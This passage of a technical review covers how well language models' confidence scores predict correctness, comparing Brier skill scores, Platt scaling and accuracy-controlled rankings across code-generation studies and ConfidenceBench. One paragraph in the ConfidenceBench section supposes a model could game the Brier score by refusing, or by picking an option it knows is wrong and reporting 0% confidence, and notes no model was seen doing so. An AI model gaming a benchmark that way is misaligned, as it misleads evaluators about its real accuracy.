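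Both methods need token probabilities, which Merdjanovska and colleagues could not get for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For that model, they could break ties only by asking for its confidence several times. Averaging four stated confidences raised stepwise AUARC from 0.771 to 0.790 and used almost four times as many tokens.

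## Code generation: four confidence measures against the base rate

Kim and Kang compared two scores for the same answer, which doesn't show whether either one beats a constant. Studies of generated code usually check this. In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) reported every confidence measure, including token probabilities and stated confidences, as a Brier skill score against the base rate, so zero always means the measure did only as well as predicting the base rate every time. The models were OpenAI's Codex and GPT-3.5 and the open model CodeGen2-16B, all long since superseded.

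### Three tasks and two definitions of correct

| Task | Test set | Size | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function synthesis: write a Python function from a description | HumanEval | 164 | Passing the tests |
| | MBPP | 880 | Passing the tests |
| Line completion: fill in one line of a function | DyPyBench, from 50 open-source projects | 1,988 | Passing the tests, or exact match |
| Program repair: rewrite one faulty line | Defects4J | 120 | Passing the tests, or exact match |
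| | SStubs | 3,000 | Exact match |

Exact match counts code as correct only if its text is the same as the original or repaired line, so it rejects equivalent code that is written differently. Testing accepts code however it is written, but incomplete tests let some faulty code pass.

The study compared average token probability, whole-sequence probability, verbalised confidence and P(True). The first is the arithmetic mean of the token probabilities, and the second is their product. For verbalised confidence, the study gave the model its own code in a new prompt and requested a number. It used P(True) both in the usual normalised version and as the raw probability of the token "True".

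Spiess and colleagues added the length of the answer in characters, scaled between 0 and 1. Anyone can count characters without access to the model, so a confidence measure that does no better than length is hard to justify.

GPT-3.5 passed the tests on about 72% of the MBPP problems, so always reporting 72% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.72 × 0.28, or about 0.20. Its average token probability had a Brier score of 0.22, which is a skill score of −0.09 relative to that baseline. On line completion, always reporting the base rate would give a Brier score of 0.22. The model's whole-sequence probability scored 0.23 on that task, slightly worse than its average token probability on MBPP, but its skill score was better, at −0.03.

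### Raw scores and rescaled scores

The table gives GPT-3.5's skill before and after Platt scaling, which replaces each confidence p with

1 / (1 + exp(−(α ln p + β)))

Spiess and colleagues fitted α and β on four-fifths of the marked answers and applied them to the remaining fifth, repeating this five times. On every dataset except SStubs, an answer counted as correct if it passed the tests.

| | Line completion | HumanEval | MBPP | Defects4J | SStubs |
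|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | −0.87 → +0.08 | −0.18 → −0.02 | −0.09 → 0.00 | −3.39 → −0.03 | −2.94 → +0.02 |
| Whole-sequence probability | −0.03 → +0.07 | −1.70 → +0.15 | −2.50 → +0.07 | −0.63 → −0.05 | −0.50 → +0.03 |
| Verbalised confidence | −0.92 → 0.00 | −0.24 → −0.05 | −0.17 → +0.02 | −2.72 → −0.09 | −2.09 → 0.00 |
| P(True), raw | −0.13 → 0.00 | −0.47 → +0.12 | −0.64 → +0.09 | +0.05 → +0.05 | −0.01 → 0.00 |
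| P(True), normalised | −0.15 → 0.00 | +0.01 → +0.14 | −0.11 → +0.11 | −0.30 → +0.04 | −0.34 → +0.01 |
| Answer length | −0.99 → 0.00 | −0.03 → −0.03 | −0.10 → +0.01 | −2.43 → −0.06 | −2.26 → 0.00 |
| Share correct | 33% | 65% | 72% | 19% | 20% |
| Base-rate floor | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Before rescaling, only four of the 65 combinations of model, test set and measure (excluding length) across all three models have positive skill, meaning they beat the base rate. All four use P(True), and the highest skill score is 0.05, on a test set where GPT-3.5 fixed only 23 bugs.

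The average token probability is high whether or not the code works, so it does worst where most answers are wrong. The product of the token probabilities, which is the whole-sequence probability, is close to zero for anything as long as a function. On MBPP its skill score was −2.50, close to the −2.58 that a constant confidence of 0 would have had. The ECE of these two measures ranged from 0.09 to 0.73 across models and tasks.

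A confidence measure can be very badly calibrated and still rank code usefully. When the average token probability of a line completion was above 90%, the line passed its tests only 52% of the time. But only about a third of all completions passed, so those with high scores were still more likely than average to be correct. Platt scaling raised this measure's skill score from −0.87 to +0.08 for GPT-3.5. On HumanEval, the whole-sequence probability had an even lower raw skill score of −1.70, but its AUROC of 0.77 was the highest in the study, and rescaling raised its skill score to +0.15.

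Rescaling revealed almost no information in verbalised confidence. Its skill was negative in all 13 combinations of model and test set before rescaling, and never above 0.02 afterwards. Answer length had a higher AUROC than verbalised confidence in seven of the 13 combinations and tied with it in three. This may be partly because the models had trouble giving a number when asked. The software recorded 0.5 after several replies without a number, and on average 14% of Codex's values were exactly 0.5, compared with 4% of GPT-3.5's.

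Rescaling looks much better when measured by ECE. Average ECE over all the measures fell from 0.32 to 0.03. For the measures that ended with a skill of at least 0.05, it fell from 0.38 to 0.05, so the useful measures finished with a higher ECE than the overall average. A score unrelated to correctness ends in bucket collapse because its best α is near zero. Spiess and colleagues therefore omitted ECE from their table of rescaled results wherever skill was below 0.05.

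*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) checks for the same problem with "bin coverage", the number of confidence bins that contain any answers. Low coverage reveals a collapsed score, but random numbers would fill every bin, so bin coverage can't replace the skill score.

Rescaling also needs answers marked correct or incorrect from the task it will be applied to. In repeated samples, it could take more than 64 marked answers for skill to become positive. When a correction fitted on one function-writing set was applied to the other, average skill fell only from 0.14 to 0.12. But when Spiess and colleagues fitted the whole-sequence correction on line completion and used it on functions, average skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28. A whole function has a far lower sequence probability than a single line, and GPT-3.5's pass rates were about twice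 as high on functions as on line completion.

### What a different definition of correct does

GPT-3.5's line completions can be marked either way, so they show how much the choice of label matters. The skill scores here were calculated after Platt scaling.

| | Passing the tests | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 33% | 24% |
| Base-rate floor | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Skill: whole-sequence probability | +0.07 | +0.38 |
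| Skill: average token probability | +0.08 | +0.31 |
| Skill: verbalised confidence | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Skill: P(True), either version | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Skill: answer length | 0.00 | +0.06 |

The stricter definition lowers the base rate and with it the floor. If a measure's Brier score stayed at 0.20, its skill would fall from +0.10 to −0.10. The whole-sequence probability gained skill because its Brier score fell from 0.21 to 0.11. It is the probability of one exact text, and exact match tests whether that text was the right one. The token scores are much less informative about whether the code works. Even length gains some skill under exact match, presumably because short lines are easier to reproduce word for word.

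Both labels are noisy. About half of the completions that passed the tests differed from the original line, and some exact matches failed because test results varied between runs. Random errors in the labels limit the skill that any confidence measure can reach.

Code summaries can't be checked by running tests, so researchers have to choose a cut-off for counting one as correct. In *Enhancing Trust in LLM-Generated Code Summaries with Calibrated Confidence Scores*, Virk, Devanbu and Ahmed (2024) counted a summary as correct if it was similar enough to one written by a human. Depending on the setting, 10% to 30% of summaries qualified, so always predicting the base rate would give a Brier score between 0.09 and 0.21. In one of their examples, a good summary and a poor one had raw confidences of 0.81 and 0.82, which their method changed to 0.87 and 0.42. They also found that the early tokens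 of a summary were better calibrated than the later ones, which had very high probabilities because the rest of a sentence is easy to predict once it is under way.

### Retrieved examples

P(True) had no skill on line completion even after rescaling. Spiess and colleagues then added five earlier completions to GPT-3.5's prompt, each labeled correct or incorrect. They picked these examples either at random or with BM25, a standard search formula that finds texts with similar words.

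| Normalised P(True) on line completion | Raw skill | Rescaled skill |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| Five random examples | −0.29 | 0.00 |
| Five similar examples | +0.08 | +0.15 |

When the prompt included similar examples, P(True) beat every other measure on this task, and its ECE after rescaling was 0.02. Random examples did not help, so just showing the model the format was not enough.

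The result may mean that GPT-3.5 judged its code better after seeing comparable cases, or that it picked up the pass rate among similar completions. Similar completions probably often come from the same project, and some projects have harder code or less reliable tests than others. A baseline that reports how many of the five retrieved completions passed would help to separate these explanations, but the study doesn't include one. On function synthesis, where the problems are self-contained, similar examples had no clear advantage over random ones after rescaling (0.18 against 0.16 on HumanEval, and 0.14 against 0.16 on MBPP).

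### How large a skill score must be to matter

Spiess and colleagues compare a skill of 0.15 with two well-regarded forecasts. Germany's weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast, and the data-journalism site FiveThirtyEight reported about 0.13 for its World Cup predictions.

These comparisons set a low standard. The 0.05 threshold comes from the weather service's page on seasonal forecasts, which look months ahead, and football matches depend heavily on luck, so nobody could get close to a skill of 1 on either. Unless the tests are unreliable, a program either passes or doesn't, and running it shows which. Code confidence therefore has much more room for improvement than football forecasts do.

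It helps to turn the score back into pass rates. For a perfectly calibrated measure, skill is the variance of the confidences divided by a(1 − a). With a pass rate of one third, a skill of 0.15 could come from either of these sets of confidences:

- half the completions at 52% and half at 15%
- 8% of the completions at 95% and the rest at 28%

The skill score shows that a measure contains information, but who can use it depends on the spread of its confidences. A developer who wants to skip reviewing safe code can't use the first set, because no completion in it is safe. With the second set, the same developer can accept one completion in twelve with few errors. The first set is better for someone who only has to decide which half of the code to review first. At a skill of 0.05, an even split would be 44% and 23%, which is still enough to decide the order of review but not to trust any of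 the code.

### Confidence in single lines and tokens

A single confidence score for a long program doesn't show a developer which parts are likely to be wrong. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* therefore assigns confidence to individual lines and tokens. Gros and Devanbu had GPT-4o and the small open model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write functions for problems from four test sets. When a function failed its tests, they used two stronger models to search for the smallest repair that would pass. They labeled every line or token that the repair changed as wrong.

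The table shows the skill for GPT-4o's lines after Platt scaling, with each test set's base rate as the reference. RepoCod contains real functions from popular GitHub projects, while the other sets consist of self-contained exercises.

| | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | RepoCod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the line | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Agreement with five further samples | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
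| Verbalised confidence for each line | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Probe trained on the other three sets | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Verbalised confidence was useless for GPT-3.5, but for GPT-4o it is the best measure on the three sets of exercises. GPT-4o is a stronger model, and the prompt let it reason before it rated the lines. On RepoCod, agreement among samples is the best measure.

The probe is a small network trained on the internal activity of a 0.5-billion-parameter model while that model processes GPT-4o's code. With all four test sets pooled for training and testing, the probe's skill was 0.19 for lines and 0.14 for tokens, compared with 0.03 and 0.02 for the plain token probability. Its results are much weaker in the table, where it was not trained on the test set.

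Pooling can produce skill by itself, as in Hamill and Juras's example of the two islands. GPT-4o solved 85% of the HumanEval+ problems in the final data, 77% of MBPP+, 55% of LiveCodeBench and 25% of RepoCod. Calculated from the published counts, a predictor that simply reported the pass rate of each problem's set would have a skill of 0.14 for whole solutions. The paper gives no base rates for lines, so the same calculation isn't possible for them, but some of the probe's pooled skill may well come from recognising the type of problem.

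### Newer coding models

Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025), in *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, use such differences to correct the token score separately for groups of problems, defined by code length, prompt length, complexity and programming language. On three open reasoning models, including gpt-oss-20b, this raised skill by up to 1.03 over the raw token score and by up to 0.37 over ordinary rescaling. Skill can't exceed 1, so the raw score's skill must have been below zero where the gain was 1.03, and that gain mostly reflects how bad the raw score was. The gain of 0.37 is a real improvement on standard practice, though using each group's pass rate alone might achieve part of it.

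Stated confidence has become informative for coding agents too. *EET* (2026) uses it to stop agents early when they repair real software issues with GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. Between 64% and 93% of repairs with a stated confidence above 90% passed, depending on the agent and model, compared with only 9% to 14% of those below 40%. These gaps are far larger than any found with GPT-3.5's verbalised confidence, although an agent is still badly overconfident if only 64% of its repairs pass when it states a confidence above 90%.

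Token scores have not improved in the same way, at least in small models. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested four open code models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On BigCodeBench, a set of tasks that use many software libraries, CodeLlama passed only 6.5% of the time, and its average token probability was higher for failing programs (0.956) than for passing ones (0.943). Platt scaling cut the Brier score from 0.856 to 0.061, but always predicting the 6.5% base rate would also score 0.061 (0.065 × 0.935), so the skill was only 0.001. Across the four models and two rescaling methods, the highest skill was 0.041.

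Grotov and Malykh (2026), in *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, include the constant as a row in their results. They predict whether an agent's next piece of code will run without an error. The agent is Qwen3-Coder-480B. A separate 4-billion-parameter model computes the probability of each token in the agent's output, and a logistic regression turns these probabilities into a confidence.

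| | ECE | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at the base rate | 0.008 | 0.129 | 0 |
| Small model without extra training | 0.015 | 0.127 | 0.019 |
| Small model trained on the agent's output | 0.024 | 0.101 | 0.215 |

ECE ranks the three in exactly the reverse order of skill.

Grotov and Malykh also made the agent plan again, instead of running its code, whenever the confidence fell below a threshold. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, the share of runs that ended in an error fell from 21% to 15%, and the agent used 14% fewer tokens. But the share of tasks it solved also fell, from 49% to 44%. The skill of 0.215 was for predicting whether code runs, and code that runs may not solve the problem. The rule also blocked some code that would have worked, and planning again did not always lead to a solution.

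## ConfidenceBench: which constant to use when models differ in accuracy

Spiess and colleagues compared each code model's confidence with that model's own pass rate. ConfidenceBench, a test of verbalised confidence from July 2026, instead uses the same fixed number as the baseline for every model. This makes its league table easy to read, but the models' accuracy ranges from 55% to 83%, and a fixed number is much harder to beat at some accuracies than at others.

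### Two hundred private questions

In *Confidence Bench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues describe 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. One of the authors wrote them all by hand, and they stay private so that they can't leak into training data. There are 50 in each category:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning | Where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over |
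| High-precision mathematics | The third decimal digit of √867 times √456, rounded |
| Word lookup | The fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel |
| Unknowable | The colour of a certain street kiosk in Madrid on a certain day |

The model gives its answer and a probability from 0 to 100 in one reply. The prompt defines 25 as a random guess among the four options. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered every question three times. Three of the fifteen are GPT-5 at different levels of reasoning effort. One human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question.

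Some replies contained no usable answer, mostly because a model declined to reproduce text from a copyrighted book. The paper scores each refusal as a randomly chosen answer at 25% confidence, arguing that leaving refusals out would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they are.

An early version of the benchmark's website, *Confidence Bench*, had 100 questions and a harsher scoring rule, under which a fully confident answer earned 10 points if right and lost 100 if wrong. A human tester scored 397, while the best of three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored −574. On the new version, two models have a slightly better Brier score than the human.

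### The chance floor and each model's own floor

The benchmark's reference point is the chance floor, the expected Brier score of 0.1875 for random guesses at 25% confidence. Five of the fifteen models do worse, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that several models are worse than calibrated guessing "despite reasonable accuracy".

The last two columns of the table, which are not in the paper, are calculated from its accuracies and Brier scores, with each model's own base-rate floor, a(1 − a), as the reference.

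| | Accuracy | Brier score | Own base-rate floor | Skill against own floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.103 | 0.182 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.103 | 0.143 | +0.28 |
| Human tester | 0.705 | 0.105 | 0.208 | +0.50 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.766 | 0.117 | 0.179 | +0.35 |
| GPT-5 High | 0.758 | 0.121 | 0.183 | +0.34 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.721 | 0.131 | 0.201 | +0.35 |
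| GPT-5 Nano | 0.705 | 0.133 | 0.208 | +0.36 |
| GPT-5 Low | 0.749 | 0.141 | 0.188 | +0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.690 | 0.145 | 0.214 | +0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.745 | 0.149 | 0.190 | +0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.708 | 0.183 | 0.207 | +0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.673 | 0.191 | 0.220 | +0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.606 | 0.227 | 0.239 | +0.05 |
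| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.578 | 0.251 | 0.244 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.48 |

The five models that fail the chance floor are the last five in the table. Two of them, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, still beat their own base rates, so their confidences carry some information about which answers are right. Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly matches its base rate, Claude Sonnet 4 is slightly below its own, and only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is far below. Claude Opus 4.1 even has marginally more skill than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which passes the chance floor.

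Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie for first at 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that score largely by being right more often. Six other models have higher skill than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the human tester has higher skill than any model.

The paper also finds that larger models have better Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation. For GPT-5 this advantage disappears after the adjustment, since Nano, Mini, Standard and High all have a skill of about 0.35. Gemini 2.5 Flash moves ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the Claude family, the larger model keeps its lead in every comparison.

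Small differences in the last column mean little. The three runs use the same 200 questions, so the paper's run-to-run standard deviations don't include the variation that would come from choosing different questions. Even counting only run-to-run variation, Opus 4.1's 0.191 is within one standard deviation (0.005) of the chance floor.

The published table also appears to omit refusals, despite the rule. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy of 0.606, for instance, is impossible over 600 answers but possible over the 561 usable ones it gave. GPT-5 Nano has the most refusals, 112 of 600. Adding them back at 25% confidence, and assuming a quarter of the random answers are right, would worsen its Brier score from 0.133 to about 0.143 but raise its skill from 0.36 to about 0.39. Skill would rise because the added answers are mostly wrong and have low confidence. With refusals included, the same five models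 would still fail the chance floor.

### Why an honest 50% loses to a guess at 25%

A model that is right half the time and always reports 50% has a Brier score of 0.25. This is worse than the guesser's 0.1875, although the model gets twice as many answers right. Both are perfectly calibrated, and neither's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. The guesser scores better because three quarters of its answers are wrong, which makes their correctness easier to predict.

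The base-rate floor is higher than the chance floor of 0.1875 at every accuracy between 25% and 75%. The skill a model in that range needs to match the guesser's score is 0.25 at an accuracy of 50%, 0.22 at 60% and 0.11 at 70%. All five models that failed were less than 70% accurate. Above 75%, the chance floor is easier to pass than the base-rate floor. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had claimed 100% confidence in every answer, it would have scored 0.173 and passed the chance floor.

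The 50% model would not benefit from lowering its confidence to 25%, since it would then score 0.3125 on its own answers. To get the guesser's score, it would also have to give the guesser's answers. The chance floor therefore compares a model's answers and confidence with the guesser's, whereas the base-rate floor keeps the model's answers and replaces only its confidence.

This also affects refusals. A refusal receives an average Brier penalty of 0.1875, so a model with a 50% chance of being right gets a better expected score by refusing than by answering and honestly reporting 50%. A model that can rule out one option could do even better by deliberately choosing that option and reporting 0% confidence, which would get a perfect Brier score for the question. The Brier score is proper for the confidence in a given answer, but it doesn't reward giving the best answer. There is no sign that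 any model did this, and doing it would lower the model's accuracy, which is reported alongside the Brier score.

A very low accuracy can look good for the same reason. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that on four-option questions in Chinese, LLaMA-3 was right 23.1% of the time, which is below chance. Its Brier score of 0.196 was nevertheless the second best among the non-English languages. A constant at 23.1% would have scored 0.178, so the skill was about −0.10. The paper advises against interpreting calibration metrics at all when accuracy is at or below chance. (It also gives an ECE of 0.419 for Chinese, the worst of any language, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that the confidences clustered around 23%.)

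### A constant for each kind of question

The four categories of ConfidenceBench differ a lot in difficulty. Nearly all models do well on the mathematics questions, but nobody can work out the answer to a question about the colour of a kiosk in Madrid. A model could therefore earn a good skill score just by recognising each question's category.

Suppose a model answers 50 mathematics questions and gets 90% right, and 50 unknowable questions and gets 30% right. Three predictors score its answers:

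| | Mathematics | Unknowable | Overall Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constant: always 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Two constants: 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| The model's own confidence (invented) | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The model's skill is 0.29 against the single constant. It falls to −0.13 against the two constants because, within each category, the model's confidence scores worse than repeating the category's average accuracy. As in Murphy's decomposition, category constants lower the baseline's Brier score by the variance of the category accuracies, here 0.3² = 0.09, so they are never easier to beat than one overall constant.

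The human tester's results allow this calculation with real data. The paper gives accuracies of 88% for mathematics, 92% for spatial reasoning, 56% for word lookup and 28% for the unknowable questions. These average 66%, which the calculation uses instead of the 70.5% that the paper states for the whole test. A single constant would score 0.224, and a separate constant for each category would score 0.157. The tester's 0.105 beats both, with a skill of 0.53 against the single constant and 0.33 against the category constants. More than half of the tester's lead over the single constant could therefore have come from knowing which category each question belonged to.

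The paper shows category accuracies only in a chart, and only for some models, but a model's lead over the single constant indicates how much its category accuracies can vary before it loses its lead over the stricter floor. Gemini 2.5 Flash loses that lead if its four category accuracies have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points or more, and Claude Opus 4.1 does at 17. The human tester's standard deviation was 26 points. Both models probably fall below the stricter floor, in which case none of the five would have skill within the categories.

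The right constant for a category isn't always obvious in advance. Models should get 25% of the unknowable questions right, but the paper reports that the better models got far more right while stating about 25% confidence. The questions presumably contain clues, such as some colours being more common for kiosks than others. These models were therefore underconfident, and a constant of 25% would be a poor reference for them.

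Hamill and Juras suggest calculating a skill score for each category and averaging those scores instead of the floors. This gives every category equal influence, whereas averaging the floors gives more to categories where the outcome is more uncertain. But a category's skill can easily be undefined, for example when a model gets all 50 mathematics questions right and the floor is therefore zero. They also warn that a floor taken from the test data itself is slightly too low in small samples, which makes skill look worse than it is. With 50 questions in a category, the floor is expected to be about 2% too low. Finally, they advise putting the constants through the same scoring procedure first to check that their skill is zero.

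### Accuracy as a confounder

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that ECE and the Brier score favour accurate models even when those models are no better at judging their own answers. ConfidenceBench is one case of this wider problem.

The proof starts with two models that both give every answer the same confidence. As with any constant predictor, their ECE and Brier scores depend on their accuracy. If both always state 90%, but one is right 60% of the time and the other 80%, their ECEs are 0.30 and 0.10 and their Brier scores are 0.33 and 0.17. The second model therefore looks much better calibrated, even though both state the same confidence on every answer.

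The more general version lets confidence vary. It assumes that two models have the same spread of confidences on their right answers and the same spread on their wrong answers, and differ only in how many they get right. If L₁ is the average squared error on right answers and L₀ on wrong ones, then a model with accuracy a has

Brier score = a × L₁ + (1 − a) × L₀

which is a straight line in a. Overconfident models have a larger L₀ than L₁, so the score improves as accuracy rises. For ECE, if both models are overconfident in every bin, the gap between them is the accuracy gap multiplied by (1 − μ₁ + μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean confidences on right and wrong answers. With means of 0.9 and 0.8, a 20-point lead in accuracy lowers the ECE by 0.18.

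Yang and colleagues then checked this on open models. They compared large models with small ones (for example, Llama 3.1 with 70 and 8 billion parameters), and models that reasoned at length with the same models reasoning briefly or not at all. Eight pairs answered five sets of factual and reasoning questions, giving 40 comparisons. The correlation between the accuracy gap and the ECE gap was −0.670, with a 95% interval from −0.81 to −0.45. A larger lead in accuracy tended to come with a lower ECE relative to the other model in the pair.

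The correlation alone can't show that the advantage in calibration is spurious, because more accurate models may also be better at estimating whether their answers are correct, which would produce the same pattern. The 40 points also share models and questions, so the interval is probably too narrow.

Michael and colleagues found a related pattern in 11 commercial and open models. The models were overconfident on the hardest tests, such as logic puzzles from a law-school entrance exam, and mostly underconfident on easy science questions. Psychologists call the same pattern in people the hard-easy effect. Its simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal that falls less than accuracy does as questions get harder.

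Their life-expectancy test compares models with nearly equal accuracy. Nobody can predict a stranger's age at death well, so even the best possible answers would average only 56.8% accuracy. The reasoning models averaged 54.2% and the chat models 52.8%, a difference too small to explain the reasoning models' much lower ECE. The reasoning models also adjusted their confidence better to difficulty. When the best achievable success rate fell by 10 points, overconfidence rose by about 7 points in the chat models and by less than 2 in the reasoning models. At least on this task, the reasoning models either were better calibrated or had memorised the life tables.

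### Three ways to match models

Yang and colleagues propose accuracy-controlled evaluation, or ACE, which compares two models in three ways. They call these views.

- **Instance-aligned.** Only questions that both models got right or both got wrong count. Both models then have the same accuracy on the remaining questions.
- **Distribution-aligned.** All answers count, but with weights. If model A is more accurate than model B, each of A's right answers gets the weight a_B / a_A and each of its wrong answers gets (1 − a_B) / (1 − a_A), so that A's weighted accuracy equals B's. To bring a model from 80% down to 50%, the weights are 0.625 and 2.5.
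- **Candidate-aligned.** Both models rate the same pool of answers, made up of A's answer and B's answer to each question.

ConfidenceBench applied all three to verbalised confidence, P(True) and agreement among ten samples, and scored each with ECE and the Brier score. In 265 of 720 comparisons (37%), the model with the better ordinary score had the worse score after matching. These reversals were much more common when the two models' accuracies were more than 10 points apart, but the rate did not keep rising as the gap grew further.

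Some reversals are noise, because a tiny gap can easily change sign. Yang and colleagues resampled the questions 2,000 times, and 122 of the 265 reversals held in at least 95% of the resamples. At least one of the three views reversed the ordinary ranking in 72% of cases for ECE and 70% for the Brier score. These figures fell to 26% and 38% when both the ordinary gap and the matched gap had to be clearly different from zero. Even the stricter figures are high, given that many papers report the ordinary ranking without any adjustment.

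They recommend using the distribution-aligned view by default and the instance-aligned view as a check. In 79% of cases, the two views agreed on whether a ranking reversed.

### What matching on outcomes discards

Two of the views select or weight answers by whether they turned out to be right, which forecasters have long known to be risky. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) compare an ideal forecast with a deliberately bad one that always predicts far too high. Over all cases, the ideal forecast has a mean squared error of 0.67 and the bad one 6.96. On only the 5% of cases with the highest outcomes, the bad forecast has the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12, because its predictions are always high. Lerch and colleagues advise grouping cases by the forecast, which is known beforehand, and never by the outcome.

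ACE is less extreme because it keeps both right and wrong answers. But the instance-aligned view also encourages looking separately at the questions both models got wrong. The best possible confidence on those questions is zero, so a model that always reported 0% would get the best score on them.

The instance-aligned view also drops every question that only one of the two models answered correctly. It keeps a median of 78% of the questions. The lowest share is 55%, for the two Llama models on FreshQA, a set of factual questions. According to the published accuracies, only the 70-billion-parameter model was right on 31% of the full set, and only the 8-billion-parameter model was right on 14%. Both are right on about a third of the remaining questions, although the larger model's accuracy on the full set was 49%. The larger model's confidence on the questions that only it answered correctly,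 arguably the most interesting ones, has no effect on the result.

The distribution-aligned view keeps all the questions but has a different defect. Its ranking of two models can depend on which accuracy is chosen as the target for reweighting. For example, if model A is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence, and model B is right 50% of the time and always reports 50%, both have an ECE of zero. Reweighting A's answers to 50% accuracy leaves its stated confidence at 80%, so its ECE rises to 0.30 and B ranks higher. Reweighting B's answers to 80% accuracy instead gives B an ECE of 0.30, and A ranks higher. Yang and colleagues use the weaker model's accuracy as the target.

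This happens because the reweighting assumes that a model's confidence on right answers and its confidence on wrong ones would each stay the same if its accuracy changed. Yang and colleagues list this assumption among the method's conditions. It is reasonable for a model that is confident about everything, but wrong for a well-calibrated model, which would be less confident if it were right less often. The method therefore penalises a strong model for confidence that its accuracy justifies.

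Reweighting can also make a result depend heavily on a few answers. GPT-OSS-120B at high reasoning effort got 93% of the 200 LiveBench reasoning questions right. Reweighting its answers to match the 69% accuracy of its low-effort version gives its 14 wrong answers almost a third of the total weight.

The candidate-aligned view avoids these problems. Both models rate the same answers, so the labels and base rate are the same without any selection by outcome. The Brier score and the skill score must therefore rank the models the same way. But this view measures how well a model judges a pool of answers that includes another model's, so deciding whether to trust a model's confidence in its own answer requires a different test.

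### How much of this a skill score already corrects

Models A and B, with their constants of 80% and 50%, both have a skill of exactly zero. A skill score against each model's own base rate gives no credit for accuracy alone, without discarding or reweighting anything. It can also reverse a ranking by Brier score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Brier score of GPT-OSS-120B's verbalised confidence improved from 0.175 at low reasoning effort to 0.145 at high effort. But accuracy rose from 65% to 81%, which also lowered the Brier score of the constant baseline, and skill fell from 0.23 to 0.05.

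The results tables in Yang and colleagues' paper contain enough to repeat this for seven pairs of models on five question sets, 35 comparisons in all. For the Brier score of verbalised confidence, the rankings reversed as follows (the first row is calculated from the published accuracies and scores):

| Adjustment | Reversals out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Skill against each model's own base rate | 5 |
| Instance-aligned | 13 |
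| Distribution-aligned | 15, plus 2 ties |

All five skill reversals are also reversals in the distribution-aligned view, and all five favour the less accurate model. The other ten distribution-aligned reversals come mostly from badly overconfident models, such as the two Llama models on FreshQA. The small Llama has a skill score of −1.22 and the large one −0.28. The large model is better on both skill and the ordinary Brier score, but the small one is better under both forms of matching.

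The disagreement is over how to interpret the two models that always state 90%. The one that is right 60% of the time has a skill score of −0.38, and the one that is right 80% of the time has a skill score of −0.06, so the skill score doesn't treat them as equal either. Yang and colleagues would call this leftover confounding. But the gap reflects a real difference in calibration, because 90% is closer to the second model's accuracy, and a user who believed the stated number would be misled less. It isn't evidence that the second model is better at telling which of its answers are right, since both models state the same confidence for every answer.

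AUROC is the simplest way to test for that kind of knowledge. Two models that meet the assumption in Yang and colleagues' proof have the same AUROC, even if their accuracies differ. The distribution-aligned weights don't change AUROC either. The paper's results tables give only ECE and the Brier score, the two metrics that need the correction.

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, shows that dividing by the reference score biases skill scores. In his example, when two equally good forecasters are compared on N cases, the expected skill is −2/(N − 2) instead of zero, which is only about −0.01 for 200 cases.

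His second objection is that a perfect score is often out of reach. On ConfidenceBench, someone who answered all 150 knowable questions correctly with full confidence, and guessed the other 50 with 25% confidence, would have a skill of 0.69. Nobody could do better without lucky guesses or clues in the questions, so the human tester's 0.50 is closer to the achievable maximum than it looks.

Wheatcroft prefers the plain difference between two scores, and the choice between that and a skill score can matter. On LiveBench, GPT-OSS-20B's verbalised confidence beat its own base-rate floor by 0.076 at low effort and 0.072 at high effort. The corresponding skill scores are much further apart, at 0.32 and 0.77. At high effort the model was right 90% of the time, so the floor was only 0.094 and a similar improvement removed most of the error. Publishing the accuracy and the Brier score with the skill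 score lets readers calculate either measure.

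## KalshiBench: forecasts compared with the base rate of events

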